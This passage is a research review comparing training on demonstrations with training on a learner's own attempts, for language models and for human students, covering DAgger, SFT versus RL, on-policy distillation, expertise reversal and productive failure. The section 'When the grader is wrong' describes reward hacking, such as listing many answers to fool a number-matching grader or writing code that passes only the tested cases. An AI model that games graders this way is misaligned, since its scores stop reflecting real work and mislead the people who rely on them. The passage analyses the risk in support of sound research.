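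Suppose, as a worst case, that a copier has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step and gets everything wrong after its first mistake. Over 100 steps, it would make about 37 mistakes on average (the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ for t from 1 to 100), compared with 1 for a copier that recovers immediately after each mistake. If the chance of a mistake is 0.1% (ε = 0.001), doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps raises the expected number of mistakes from 4.9 to 18.8, close to the fourfold increase implied by the T² in the bound.

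Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task itself.
3. For every situation the learner got into, the expert supplies the action that the expert would have taken there.
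4. The learner trains on everything collected so far, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

After enough rounds of DAgger, the learner's extra loss is at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the best error rate the learner can reach in the situations that come up during training, most of which result from its own actions. The factor u is the most loss a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over right after it. With u = 1 and the same T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the main term is 1 instead of 100. If a single mistake can ruin the whole task, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. DAgger therefore helps when the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

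In a kart-racing video game, Ross and colleagues found that more recordings of a human expert didn't help a learner that only copied the expert, because the expert's laps were so similar. After 15 rounds of training, with about one lap of data in each, the DAgger learner never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the learner that only copied the expert often got stuck right up against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from some distance away and the recordings contained no example of getting free.

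For a language model, the "situation" is the question plus everything written so far. When the question asks for the numbers x for which the absolute value of 2x − 5 is 9, a teacher who never forgets the second case never writes a partial solution that has forgotten it. The demonstrations therefore don't cover the situation of a student model that has just written "so x = 7, and the answer is". Reasoning traces reduce the problem, since they often contain a mistake and its correction, but these are the teacher's mistakes, and the student may make different ones.

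The argument from DAgger supports training on text the learner wrote. It does not favor grading that text only as right or wrong, because the expert in DAgger supplies a correct action at every step.

### When the penalty for length disappears

For more than a decade, many researchers took the T² bound as a basic weakness of copying. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the weakness came from the way earlier work had analyzed the problem. "Behavior cloning" is the robotics term for plain copying, and SFT is behavior cloning for text. The older analysis starts from an error rate per step and asks how bad things can get. Foster and colleagues ask how many complete demonstrations a learner needs if it minimizes the logarithmic loss, which is the loss that SFT uses. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they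 find, up to a constant factor,

shortfall in reward ≤ R · log|Π| / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest total reward for the task, and |Π| is the number of different rules of behavior that the learner could adopt. The length of the task does not appear in the formula. If the reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, then R = 1 however long the solution is.

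Longer tasks give a bad rule more opportunities to do damage, but their demonstrations also contain more evidence against it. If a candidate rule departs from the expert's choice in 1% of steps, a demonstration of 100 steps exposes at least one departure with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The chance that the rule matches the expert throughout ten such demonstrations is about one in 23,000.

If the penalty builds up at every step, R grows with the length, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the length rather than its square. A teacher model that samples its answers is not perfectly consistent, so the shortfall shrinks more slowly as demonstrations are added. In both cases, Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method does better in general without further assumptions. Their experimental results are mostly consistent with this. When they lengthened a simulated walking task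 and an Atari game, the copier did no worse relative to the expert. In a language task that required closing brackets in the right order, the copier did worse as the length grew, which they attribute to the expert's own behavior becoming more complex.

All of this assumes that the learner can represent the expert's behavior. In distillation the student is usually much smaller than the teacher, so the assumption is doubtful in the setting where language-model developers would most like to use the result. Foster and colleagues themselves expect interaction to help in practice, and they construct cases where it helps a great deal because the expert's full behavior is hard to copy but its consequences are easy to correct.

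*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies students that are too small to represent a teacher's complete behavior. That behavior may include many arbitrary choices, such as whether to solve an equation by factoring or with the quadratic formula, and a small student can waste its capacity on reproducing them. The student instead needs a value function, an estimate of how well things will turn out after each possible action. The paper presents a method, OVI, that learns efficiently if the student can represent the teacher's value function, even if it can't represent the teacher's behavior. OVI needs the teacher's choices in situations that the student reached itself. The paper also proves that no method using only recorded demonstrations can achieve the same in general.

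The experiments compared OVI with plain copying and DAgger on four small control problems, using an expert network 64 units wide and learners between 2 and 64 units wide. At 64 units, plain copying and DAgger both performed well. Both fell behind as the learner shrank, while OVI stayed ahead at every size. DAgger also uses interaction, so interaction alone was not enough to make up for a smaller network. In another test, OVI earned as much reward as the expert but still behaved differently from it.

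According to the theory, then, long solutions are a weaker reason for a student to learn from its own attempts than researchers used to think, and being too small to imitate its teacher is a stronger one. However, no one has run OVI on a large language model, and OVI's value-based updates differ from those developers use for distillation today.

### Transfer to changed rules

The best-known empirical claim is the title of a paper by Chu and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In one of their tasks, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards into an expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test on a changed rule. In the other task, the model had to navigate city streets. Training used absolute directions such as "north", and the test used relative ones such as "left".

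| Accuracy under the changed rule (%) | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation, in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

The gains from RL also transferred to changes in appearance, such as cards of a different color, while those from SFT did not. Chu and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to memorize its training data and RL tends to learn rules that apply to new cases.

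The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% after SFT seems to come more from the model still answering in the form it practiced than from a lost ability to navigate. It is still a failure, because the test prompt stated the new rule. The RL copy had also gone through SFT first, and Chu and colleagues say that RL needed this step to make the model's output format stable. Their result is therefore about how to continue training after some demonstrations. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL usually transfers better but notes that SFT on a stronger model's solutions sometimes matches or beats it, and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data. Later controlled comparisons more directly dispute the general claim that RL transfers better.

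### Forgetting

A second claim is that training on a model's own attempts does less damage to its older skills. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared copies of a model that had reached similar skill on a new task through RL or SFT, and found that the RL copies kept more of their earlier abilities. How much a copy forgot depended closely on how far it had moved from the starting model, measured as the KL divergence between the two on the new task.

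The researchers' explanation is that a new task usually has many solutions, and training on a model's own attempts tends to find one near the starting point. RL can only reinforce answers the model already gives sometimes, so it changes the model's habits in small steps. A demonstration can be far from what the model already does, and SFT pulls the model toward it even if an equally good answer was much closer. On a toy problem small enough to calculate the nearest correct solution, the researchers used SFT to teach a model that solution, and it forgot even less than a model trained by RL. If they are right, a model's own attempts protect older skills because they stay close to what it already does, and demonstrations chosen to be equally close should protect those skills too.

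Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reach a similar conclusion from experiments with Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. They attribute the benefit to on-policy data rather than to other features of RL, such as the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Sampling new attempts before every update takes a lot of compute, but they find that SFT on attempts the model produced at the start of each pass through the data also reduces forgetting substantially.

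Chen and colleagues base their theoretical argument on the difference between forward and reverse KL. SFT minimizes forward KL, which may lead the model to take probability away from old behavior in order to cover the new. RL corresponds to reverse KL, which lets the model move one part of its behavior towards the new task and leave the rest in place. They show that when the model starts out with several distinct kinds of behavior, reverse KL is not necessarily more destructive than forward KL, even though it tends to settle on a few answers.

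### Preference data from the model and from elsewhere

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) compares two sources of answers for a different kind of training, direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers to the same question and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. EuroLLM-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, wrote 64 answers to each question. A separate reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored them, and the researchers paired the best answer with a clearly worse one. They then repeated the procedure with answers from another model, aya-3B.

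EuroLLM-9B beat its starting score in 10 of 14 settings, by up to 3.6 points, when trained on its own answers. When it was trained on the other model's answers, the largest gain was 1.7 points, and several scores stayed flat or fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the data matters more than its quality.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of who wrote the answers from the effect of their quality, because the other model was a third of the size and generally scored lower, so its answers were probably worse. The gap is also smaller than the maximum gains suggest. Averaged over seven languages, the multilingual version of the training raised scores by about 0.4 points with the model's own answers and 0.2 with the other model's. In Danish, the other model's answers did better, with a gain of 1.7 points against 1.1. The contrast with SFT was much larger. SFT on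 translated reference answers lowered the same model's scores by as much as 9.9 points, although that comparison changes both the training method and the source of the data.

### On-policy distillation

The arguments so far favor training on text the student writes, but RL makes poor use of that text. A 1,000-token attempt gets one score, which carries at most one bit of information if it only marks the attempt right or wrong. On-policy distillation scores every token, so the same attempt yields 1,000 pieces of feedback. It is the closest thing to DAgger in current language-model training, but the teacher usually rates the student's token instead of supplying a better one.

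The Qwen3 Technical Report (Qwen team, 2025) compares the method with RL. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from solutions written by larger models.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | Graduate-level science questions (%) | Computation (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written solutions only | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Followed by RL | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
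| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than RL on both tests. It also raised pass@64 on the AIME from 90.0% to 93.3%, while RL left it unchanged. This fits what Yue and colleagues found for RL and ordinary distillation. As in DeepSeek's comparison, the compute figures exclude the teacher's training.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the company Thinking Machines Lab, compared the method with more SFT. The company first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 400,000 solutions written by a stronger model, which brought it to 60% on the 2024 AIME. From the trend, the company estimated that SFT would need about 2 million solutions to reach 70%. On-policy distillation with a 32-billion-parameter teacher reached 70% in about 150 training steps. The company estimated that this reduced compute by a factor of 9 if the 2 million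 solutions already existed, and about 30 if a teacher first had to write them. Both figures depend on the extrapolation, since nobody ran the longer SFT.

The post also includes an experiment on forgetting, in which a model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79% after training on a company's internal documents. On-policy distillation, with the original version of the model as the teacher, raised the score to 83% without reducing the model's knowledge of the documents. By contrast, SFT on a fixed set of a model's own answers made it worse at following instructions. The post's explanation is that the first few updates change the model slightly, so the fixed answers are no longer quite what it would write. This is somewhat at odds with Chen and colleagues' finding that slightly old data are good enough, though they did refresh their data regularly.

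In both comparisons, the student had learned from many demonstrations before it began to write its own text. Neither comparison shows that a weak model could skip that stage. The teacher's advice can also be useless if the student's text is too confused for the teacher to continue well, so the student probably has to be fairly competent before the method works.

### When the grader is wrong

One objection is that training on graded attempts reinforces whatever earns a high score, including answers that exploit flaws in the grader. If a grader accepts any response that contains the correct number, a model that lists twenty numbers will sometimes be marked correct without solving the problem, and RL will teach it to list more. A model trained on a careful teacher's solutions would be unlikely to discover this trick.

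Even rare tricks are a danger, because a long run gives them many chances to appear. In a run of 280,000 attempts, like the quantum field theory run described earlier, a trick that the model tries once in a thousand attempts will appear about 280 times. The danger is greatest on hard problems, because if honest solutions almost never occur, the trick may be the only success in its group of eight and receive the full weight of +2.65. Low pass rates therefore make learning from one's own attempts riskier as well as less efficient.

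Zhang and colleagues may have seen a mild form of this. When they collected a model's answers once, scored them and trained the model on that fixed set, its performance on Danish tasks rose by about 0.6 points. When the model kept writing new answers during training and the reward model scored them live, performance stayed within 0.2 points of where it started. They suspect that live training amplified the reward model's biases. They call the result suggestive because it covers one language and the live version used 16 answers per question instead of 64.

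The objection is more serious for some graders than for others. A program that compares one number with the correct answer is hard to exploit, though it will still reward a lucky guess. Tests for computer code are easier to exploit, because a model can write code that handles only the tested cases. A reward model that predicts human preferences is the easiest of the three to exploit. Demonstrations don't fully prevent the problem either, since a teacher model that learned a trick through RL will pass it on in its solutions.

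On-policy distillation avoids part of the problem because it gives the student a high score only for text that the teacher would have been likely to write. A trick to which the teacher assigns low probability scores poorly, even if it produces the right final answer. But the student also inherits the teacher's faults, and the method cannot reward a correct solution that the teacher would never produce. RL with a sound grader does reward such a solution, which is the main reason to keep using it once a model has no better teacher.

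## The case that the learner's skill decides

The evidence for demonstrations is strongest for beginners, while the evidence for learners' own attempts is strongest once they already succeed fairly often. Some researchers therefore hold that the better source depends on what the learner can already do. For students, this view rests on the expertise reversal effect, the finding that support that helps beginners helps advanced learners less, or harms them.

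"Expertise" here means skill at one narrow kind of task. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, notes that even preschool children can be experts in this sense, for example at folding paper. The method that works better for learners reverses as they gain expertise, but advanced learners usually still score higher than beginners under every method.

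### Training the same people from beginner to expert

Around 2000, Kalyuga and his colleagues ran a series of experiments with apprentices in technical trades. To follow the same people as their skill grew, they chose tasks narrow enough for a beginner to improve noticeably within a few weeks. The trainees first learned either from worked examples or with less guidance, then took a test. Everyone then had the same intensive training, and the researchers compared the two methods again.

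One experiment concerned relay circuits, which are built from electrically operated switches. One group studied worked examples of how to write equations for such circuits. The other group designed circuits on a screen and wrote the equations for them. The examples group did better at first, but after the training the group that worked on its own circuits did better. Two further experiments compared worked examples with ordinary problem solving. Kalyuga gives these effect sizes, where a positive number favors worked examples:

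| Task | Alternative to examples | Trainees | d at first | d after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations for circuits | Designing own circuits | 17 | 0.69 | −0.33 |
| Programs for circuits | Solving problems | 24 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Equations for circuits | Solving problems | 24 | −0.26 | −0.75 |

The advantage of examples fully reversed only in the first experiment. It shrank in the second, and in the third, where the trainees already knew something about the task, there was no clear advantage at the start. With so few trainees, each effect size has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 0.8 to 1.0, so the best evidence here is that the results moved in the same direction in all three experiments.

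Other researchers compared stronger and weaker students at a single point in time. In *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment* (2006), Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues taught 185 engineering students to calculate the resistance of electrical circuits. Some students saw a worked example before each similar problem, and others tried the problem before seeing the example. On test questions similar to the practice problems, scored out of 12, students with low pretest scores averaged 11.5 if they saw the example first and 10.8 if they tried the problem first. Students with high pretest scores averaged 11.3 with the example first and 11.8 with the problem first.

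These differences are small, partly because nearly everyone scored close to full marks. On questions that required a different sequence of steps, the students' prior knowledge did not affect which order worked better. Both groups also got examples and problems, so the experiment varied only their order.

### The pooled evidence

A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 60 studies, with 176 effect sizes and nearly 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, an account written for teachers, students with little prior knowledge learned more on average with high support than with low support (d = 0.505), and the effect reversed for students with a lot of prior knowledge, who learned more with low support (d = −0.428). Both effects are medium-sized.

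The effect grew with age and was strongest in higher education, though there were few studies of primary schools. It was weaker in languages and the humanities than in other subjects. The conditions where it was strongest suit a comparison with language models, which developers mostly train on mathematics, science and programming. But "support" covers more than worked examples. Kalyuga's review, for instance, includes studies of glossaries, narrated diagrams and restricted menus in hypertext. The pooled numbers are therefore evidence about guidance in general and don't give the size of the reversal for worked examples alone.

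These studies also don't show at what skill level the better method changes. Researchers often split their sample near the middle, as Reisslein and colleagues did, so a "high-knowledge" student in one study might count as a beginner in another.

Learners may also need some basic knowledge before examples or other help are useful. Kalyuga describes an experiment by Seufert in which the students with the least knowledge could not use the help because they lacked the basic concepts. Kalyuga therefore treated the group with intermediate knowledge as the novices when calculating the reversal. *Training for Coherence Formation When Learning From Text and Picture* describes a similar pattern, in which training students to connect text with pictures did not help those who knew too little, and sometimes held them back.

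### Why help might start to hurt

Kalyuga's main explanation is redundancy. A beginner needs the printed steps, but an advanced student already knows them and has to check the printed version against memory. According to cognitive load theory, this checking takes up working memory that the student could have used for learning. Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* reports, for example, that beginners understood extracts from Shakespeare better with line-by-line explanations, but Shakespeare experts did better without them. The experts who got explanations reported more mental effort because they could not help comparing the notes with their own interpretations.

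A worked example can also hinder a learner who already has a different method that works. Suppose a student always solves c(a + b) = f for a by dividing by c first. If the example multiplies out the bracket instead, the student has to reconcile two correct methods and may become slower or less certain with the original one.

Motivation could also play a part, because learners can find it irritating to be told to do what they already do. In a study of university students who kept learning journals, prompts helped at first but not later in the semester, when students who still received them were less motivated and put in less effort than students without prompts.

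Rey and Buchwald (2011), in *The expertise reversal effect*, tested whether cognitive load or motivation better explains the effect, using 104 students who were new to gradient descent, a method for finding the minimum of a function. They gave a randomly chosen group an introduction to make them "experts", then showed everyone animations with or without explanatory text. The text helped the novices but hurt the experts. Differences in load explained this better than differences in overall motivation, although the load measure partly overlapped with students' expectations of success.

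Random assignment makes this evidence stronger than most of the literature. When researchers compare people who already know different amounts, those people may also differ in age, ability or interest. Rey and Fischer (2013), in *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations*, also created the difference in expertise themselves, in a program that taught statistics, and found the same reversal.

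### Reasons for doubt

The reversal is better established than the explanation based on load. Researchers often measure load by asking students how difficult they found the material, and the overlap in Rey and Buchwald's experiment suggests that their answers may partly reflect confidence.

An alternative is to count how many pieces of information the learner has to consider together. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2017), in *The Expertise Reversal Effect is a Variant of the More General Element Interactivity Effect*, give the example of the equation x − 3 = 2. A beginner has to consider several symbols and how they relate, whereas someone who knows this type of equation can treat the whole equation as one piece. The count therefore depends on what is in the learner's memory, which the researcher has to estimate. Chen and colleagues accept that some mental work, such as drawing inferences, is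 hard to count. This leaves room for circular reasoning, because a researcher who finds that examples fail to help can conclude that these learners must have had few separate pieces to consider.

The results also vary. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* cites a study of students learning to construct mathematical arguments, in which worked examples were particularly effective for those with more prior knowledge. This may be because they were better at telling which parts of the examples mattered.

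A broader doubt comes from Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, a meta-analysis of 8,776 effect sizes. Students who knew more before a lesson also tended to know more afterwards, with a correlation of 0.534. But that would be true even if nobody had learned anything. To see who learned more, Simonsmeier and colleagues used the normalized gain,

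normalized gain = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before).

A student who goes from 0% to 50% and one who goes from 80% to 90% both have a normalized gain of 0.5, because each has covered half the distance to 100%. The average correlation between prior knowledge and normalized gain was −0.059, so prior knowledge accounted for less than half a percent of the variation. But the correlation in a new study would be expected to fall anywhere from −0.688 to 0.621.

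This result is compatible with expertise reversal, which is about which method works better for a student, not how much the student learns overall. If knowledge raised gains under one method and lowered them under another, its average effect could easily be near zero. The result does suggest that how much a student knows is a poor guide without knowing what kind of knowledge it is, so two students with the same pretest score may need quite different help. For instance, children who are good with whole numbers can find fractions harder because they apply whole-number rules to them.

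### A prediction about pass rates

Researchers can use a language model's starting pass rate p as a rough measure of its skill, which lets them state the view in a form that an experiment could contradict:

D(p) = gain from demonstrations − gain from own attempts,

where p is the pass rate on the training questions and both gains are in percentage points on the same new test. The two copies of the model have to start out identical and get the same questions and a comparable amount of computation. The prediction is that D is positive when p is low, falls as p rises, and crosses zero. These numbers are invented to show the pattern:

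| Starting pass rate p | Gain from demonstrations | Gain from own attempts | D(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | 1 | +13 |
| 10% | 15 | 8 | +7 |
| 30% | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| 60% | 3 | 10 | −7 |

Here the two methods are equally good at a pass rate of about 25%, where D is zero. The actual crossing point would depend on the teacher, since better demonstrations raise D at every pass rate. Dividing both gains by the room left for improvement would change how steeply D falls, but not where it crosses zero.

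If D stayed the same or increased as pass rates rose, the view would be wrong for models. D could also fall but stay positive, in which case demonstrations would become less useful but remain the better choice. Psychologists count this pattern as expertise reversal too, and Kalyuga expects it when the gap between novices and experts is narrow. To make the stronger prediction, that D turns negative, testable, researchers would have to say in advance how wide a range of pass rates should be enough to show the change.

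The causes proposed for students only partly support the idea that language models, as they become more skilled, also start to learn more from their own attempts than from examples. Redundant guidance should do models little harm, because tokens that a model already expects add almost nothing to the loss. Motivation has no obvious counterpart in models, but conflict between methods does, because supervised fine-tuning pulls a model towards the teacher's solution even when the model's own method was correct. The advantage could also shift without any of these causes, because a model's own attempts become more productive as more of them succeed.

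The prediction is less clear at the extremes. When p = 0.99, all eight attempts succeed in 92% of groups, which leaves very little for reinforcement learning to use, so D may move back towards zero unless the demonstrations make the model worse. When p is very low, the model could be too weak to benefit from the demonstrations, like the least prepared students in Seufert's experiment. Whether D falls is therefore best tested in the middle of the range.

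### Harder questions or a weaker learner

A low pass rate can come from hard questions or a weak model, and researchers often use results from one case as evidence about the other. They can measure how difficulty affects D by sorting a single model's questions by pass rate, and how skill affects it by training several models on the same questions.

There is some evidence that students learn better from examples than from producing their own answers only when they are novices and the material is complex. Chen and colleagues describe two geometry experiments from 2015 in which students learned formulas and also learned to solve problems with them. Novices learned the simple formulas better by producing the answers themselves, but learned the more complex problem solving better from worked examples. More knowledgeable students did better producing their own answers in both cases. In *Relations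 between the worked example and generation effects*, Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2016) later varied guidance, complexity and expertise separately in one design.

Chen and colleagues argue that simpler material and greater expertise have equivalent effects, because both reduce the number of pieces the learner has to handle at once. But by their account, a task can be hard even when this number is low. Memorizing the symbols of the chemical elements is hard because there are so many, but a student can learn each one separately. Two tasks with the same pass rate could therefore call for different methods.

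The experiment by Reisslein and colleagues gives another reason not to treat the pass rate as a full measure of skill. Its two groups averaged 4.5 and 9.8 out of 12 on the pretest. After a short introduction, both got about 90% of the practice steps right, but they still did better with different orders of examples and problems.

A direct test for models would use two models and two sets of questions, chosen so that the weaker model's pass rate on the easier set matches the stronger model's on the harder set. With invented numbers again:

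| | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | p = 10%, D = +7 | p = 1%, D = +13 |
| Stronger model | p = 60%, D = −7 | p = 10%, D = ? |

If only the pass rate matters, the missing value should be +7. It might be lower, say +1, if the stronger model learns more from its rare successes, or if its failed attempts are mostly sound and need only a small correction. It might be higher if hard questions depend on an idea that the stronger model hardly ever finds without help.

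The experiments with apprentices cannot separate the effect of skill from that of complexity, because the circuits became more complex as the trainees became more skilled. Researchers working with models can keep the questions fixed and vary skill by using copies of one model saved at different points in its training. This also avoids comparing a small model with a large one, since the two may differ in how well they can imitate a teacher as well as in how often they succeed.

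## The case for attempting first and being shown afterwards

The three views so far treat demonstrations and learners' own attempts as alternatives. A fourth view is that learners need both, and that they should try a problem they cannot yet solve, and fail, before they see the solution. Kapur (2015), in *Learning from Productive Failure*, describes the best-known version, which he developed in Singapore classrooms. By "failure" he means that students don't find the correct method themselves. He wants teachers to teach it to them afterwards, and he accepts that discovery without any later teaching works badly.

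This view conflicts with cognitive load theory and the expertise reversal effect, which both suggest showing beginners the method first and letting them work alone later.

### Inventing a measure of spread

In one of Kapur's studies, 133 ninth-grade students studied the standard deviation, a measure of how widely numbers are spread around their mean, a year before schools in Singapore usually teach it. Each class took one of two versions of a course that lasted four 50-minute periods. The same teacher taught both versions.

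In the failure-first version, groups of three spent two periods on a problem printed in full in Kapur and Roll's *Productive Failure*. A football club wants to hire the most consistent of three strikers. The students saw how many goals each striker scored in each of 20 seasons and had to invent a formula for consistency. All three strikers average 14 goals a season, and their season totals range from 9 to 19, so neither the mean nor the range distinguishes them. The teacher gave no help with the mathematics. In the third period, the teacher compared the groups' solutions and then explained the standard deviation. In the fourth, the students practiced on three more problems.

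In the other version, the teacher began with worked examples, each followed by a similar problem. The students solved three problems in the second period, the football problem in the third, and the same three practice problems as the other classes in the fourth.

The groups that had to invent a formula came up with about six solutions each, but none found the standard deviation. A typical idea was to add up the season-to-season changes, ignoring their direction. For the three players, Dave, Mike and Ivan, this gives 54, 84 and 91, so Mike looks almost as erratic as Ivan. Their standard deviations are 2.4, 2.6 and 3.4, which puts Mike close to Dave. The students' measure goes wrong because it depends on the order of the seasons. If Mike had scored the same 20 totals in rising order, his result would fall from 84 to 10. A student who has just invented this measure has a reason to care why the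 standard deviation compares each season with the mean and not with the season before.

The next day's test had three types of question. Procedural questions asked students to calculate and interpret a standard deviation. Conceptual questions asked them to find and fix flaws in poor measures of spread, and to explain why the standard deviation is defined the way it is. Transfer questions covered normalization, a way of comparing scores from different scales, which neither group had been taught. The two groups did equally well on the procedural questions, but the students who had failed first did better on the conceptual and transfer questions.

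Kapur and Bielaczyc (2011), in *Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure*, report mean scores from three smaller experiments with the same football problem. In each pair of scores, out of 10, the failure-first class comes first:

| What the other class did | Students | Calculation | Conceptual insight | Near transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teaching, then problems | 74 | 8.7 and 8.7 | 6.1 and 3.0 | not tested |
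| Studied other students' failed solutions, then teaching | 54 | 9.6 and 9.4 | 4.8 and 3.4 | 7.5 and 5.1 |
| Teaching that stressed ten key points, then problems | 57 | 9.5 and 9.7 | 4.4 and 3.6 | 7.9 and 7.1 |

The difference in insight in the first experiment was about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for a few hours of teaching. But each condition was a single class, so any other difference between the two classes could have contributed. The insight questions also asked students to judge flawed measures of spread, which is close to what the failure-first class had been doing. This similarity can't be the whole explanation, because the comparison class in the second experiment had also studied flawed measures and still scored lower.

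The third experiment tested whether a teacher could simply explain the important points, such as why deviations are taken from the mean and why they must be made positive. The gap in insight was much smaller than in the first experiment, but mostly because this failure-first class scored lower than the earlier one, so the result is weak evidence about how much explaining these points helps.

Kapur later found an advantage for failing first in an experiment that randomly assigned individual students and had them work alone. This is better evidence than the comparisons of whole classes.

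### Why failing might help

Kapur's first explanation is that attempting a problem activates what students already know. When asked to measure consistency, they try averages, graphs and differences, and find out what each can and cannot do. Kapur uses this to answer the objection, from cognitive load theory, that attempting first overloads working memory. The limits of working memory apply much more to new information than to familiar ideas, so a problem that students can approach with familiar ideas need not overload them, even if they have never seen the correct method.

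Kapur reports that students who produced more solutions before the lesson learned more from it. This could be because abler students do both. But when he and Bielaczyc compared three schools with high, medium and low mathematics results, the number of solutions students could produce differed much less than their results did. Failing first also helped in all three schools. This doesn't contradict expertise reversal, because even the students with high results were beginners at the standard deviation.

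Students may also notice what they lack. Loibl and Rummel (2014), in *Knowing what you don't know makes failure productive*, suggest that an attempt may leave students with only a general sense that something is missing. Comparing the attempt with the correct solution can then show them what is missing. In the football problem, a student may feel that the formula is unfair to Mike but not see that the order of the seasons is the cause until the teacher rearranges them.

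On this account, much of the benefit of attempting first depends on the lesson that follows. Loibl, Tillema and colleagues (2020) found in *The effect of contrasting cases during problem solving* that delaying instruction did not by itself improve understanding, and that students calculated better when instruction came first.

The quality of the attempts seems to matter less. In a study of 109 seventh-grade students, Kapur found that those who got hints while inventing solutions learned less than those who got none. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), a meta-analysis of 118 comparisons, found practically no difference between attempts with and without such help (g = −0.08). Kapur suggests the reason is that a poor solution gives the teacher as much to contrast with the correct method as a good one does.

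### The pooled evidence on order

In 2021, Sinha and Kapur published a meta-analysis of 53 studies, with 166 comparisons between solving problems before instruction and receiving instruction first. Kapur and Roll put the number of participants at more than 12,000. Solving problems first improved understanding and transfer by an average of g = 0.36 (95% CI 0.20 to 0.51). In the 51 comparisons that measured procedural skill, the order made almost no difference (g = −0.03).

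Sinha and Kapur also scored how closely each study followed the productive-failure design. They looked for seven features, including problems with several possible solutions, group work, and a lesson that builds on the students' own solutions. In studies with these features, effects were as large as 0.58.

The effect disappeared for children in grades 2 to 5 (g = −0.09). Sinha and Kapur suggest that young children may produce many ideas that have little to do with the concept, or may not know how to check and revise their attempts. Instruction first also had a small advantage for general skills, such as changing only one variable at a time in an experiment. A student who designs a bad experiment may get no sign that anything went wrong, whereas a football formula that gives an absurd ranking looks wrong at once.

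The larger effects in studies that followed the design closely may partly reflect weaker controls. Comparisons that randomly assigned students and changed only the order had on average 32% of the design's features, while the others had 77%. In the others, the groups could also differ in their teachers, feedback or how the lesson was presented. Sinha and Kapur found no sign that the features mattered more in one type of study than in the other, but this check can't fully separate the benefit of the features from the effect of weaker controls.

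They also estimate that the true effect is 0.87 after accounting for publication bias, but that figure deserves little weight, and the average of 0.36 is the better guide. The method behind the 0.87 uses only statistically significant results, so if the effect varies between studies, it describes the ones where the effect was large.

ETH Zurich's news story *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* reports that students who tried extra problems before key lectures in linear algebra had a pass rate 20 percent higher than usual. Those students had volunteered, so they may well have been more diligent to begin with.

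### When teaching first does better

The most careful opposing evidence comes from researchers who work on cognitive load theory. In *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction*, Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2019) randomly assigned Australian children aged about 10 to spend 15 minutes on a booklet of problems either before or after a 25-minute lesson. The children had to find the most efficient light bulb by dividing the light energy each bulb gave out by the electrical energy it used. Everyone attended the same lesson in the same lecture theater. While one group worked on the problems, the other read about an unrelated topic, so only the order differed.

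The second experiment used different children and added a step to the problems. The children had to subtract the heat energy, which was given, to find the light energy. The test came six days after the lesson in the first experiment and one day after it in the second.

| Experiment and questions | Problems first | Lesson first | d in favor of lesson first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (64 children), similar questions, out of 35 | 17.6 | 24.7 | 0.56 |
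| First, transfer questions, out of 28 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 0.47 |
| Second (71 children), similar questions, out of 48 | 21.4 | 31.1 | 0.57 |
| Second, transfer questions, out of 27 | 10.2 | 15.2 | 0.56 |

The difference on transfer questions in the first experiment narrowly missed statistical significance, and the other three were significant.

Ashman and colleagues attribute the conflict with Kapur's results to the number of pieces of information a learner has to consider together. They count eight in their first experiment and twelve in the second, well above the four or so that working memory can hold. Failing first might help, they argue, when the material is simpler or the students know more. They suggest that conceptual questions often involve fewer connected pieces than procedures do, which would explain why productive failure tends to help understanding but not calculation. They also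 criticize several studies that favor failing first for changing more than the order of teaching and problem solving. Even in Kapur's randomized experiment, the students who were taught first then had to solve one problem in many different ways, which few teachers would ask of a class that already knew the method.

Their experiments don't test this explanation directly, because neither used simple material. The extra step barely changed the effect on similar questions, and the change on transfer questions could easily have been due to chance. Chen, Woolcott and Kalyuga, in *Comparing alternative sequences of examples and problem-solving tasks*, compared simpler and more complex conceptual material and found that order made no difference for either.

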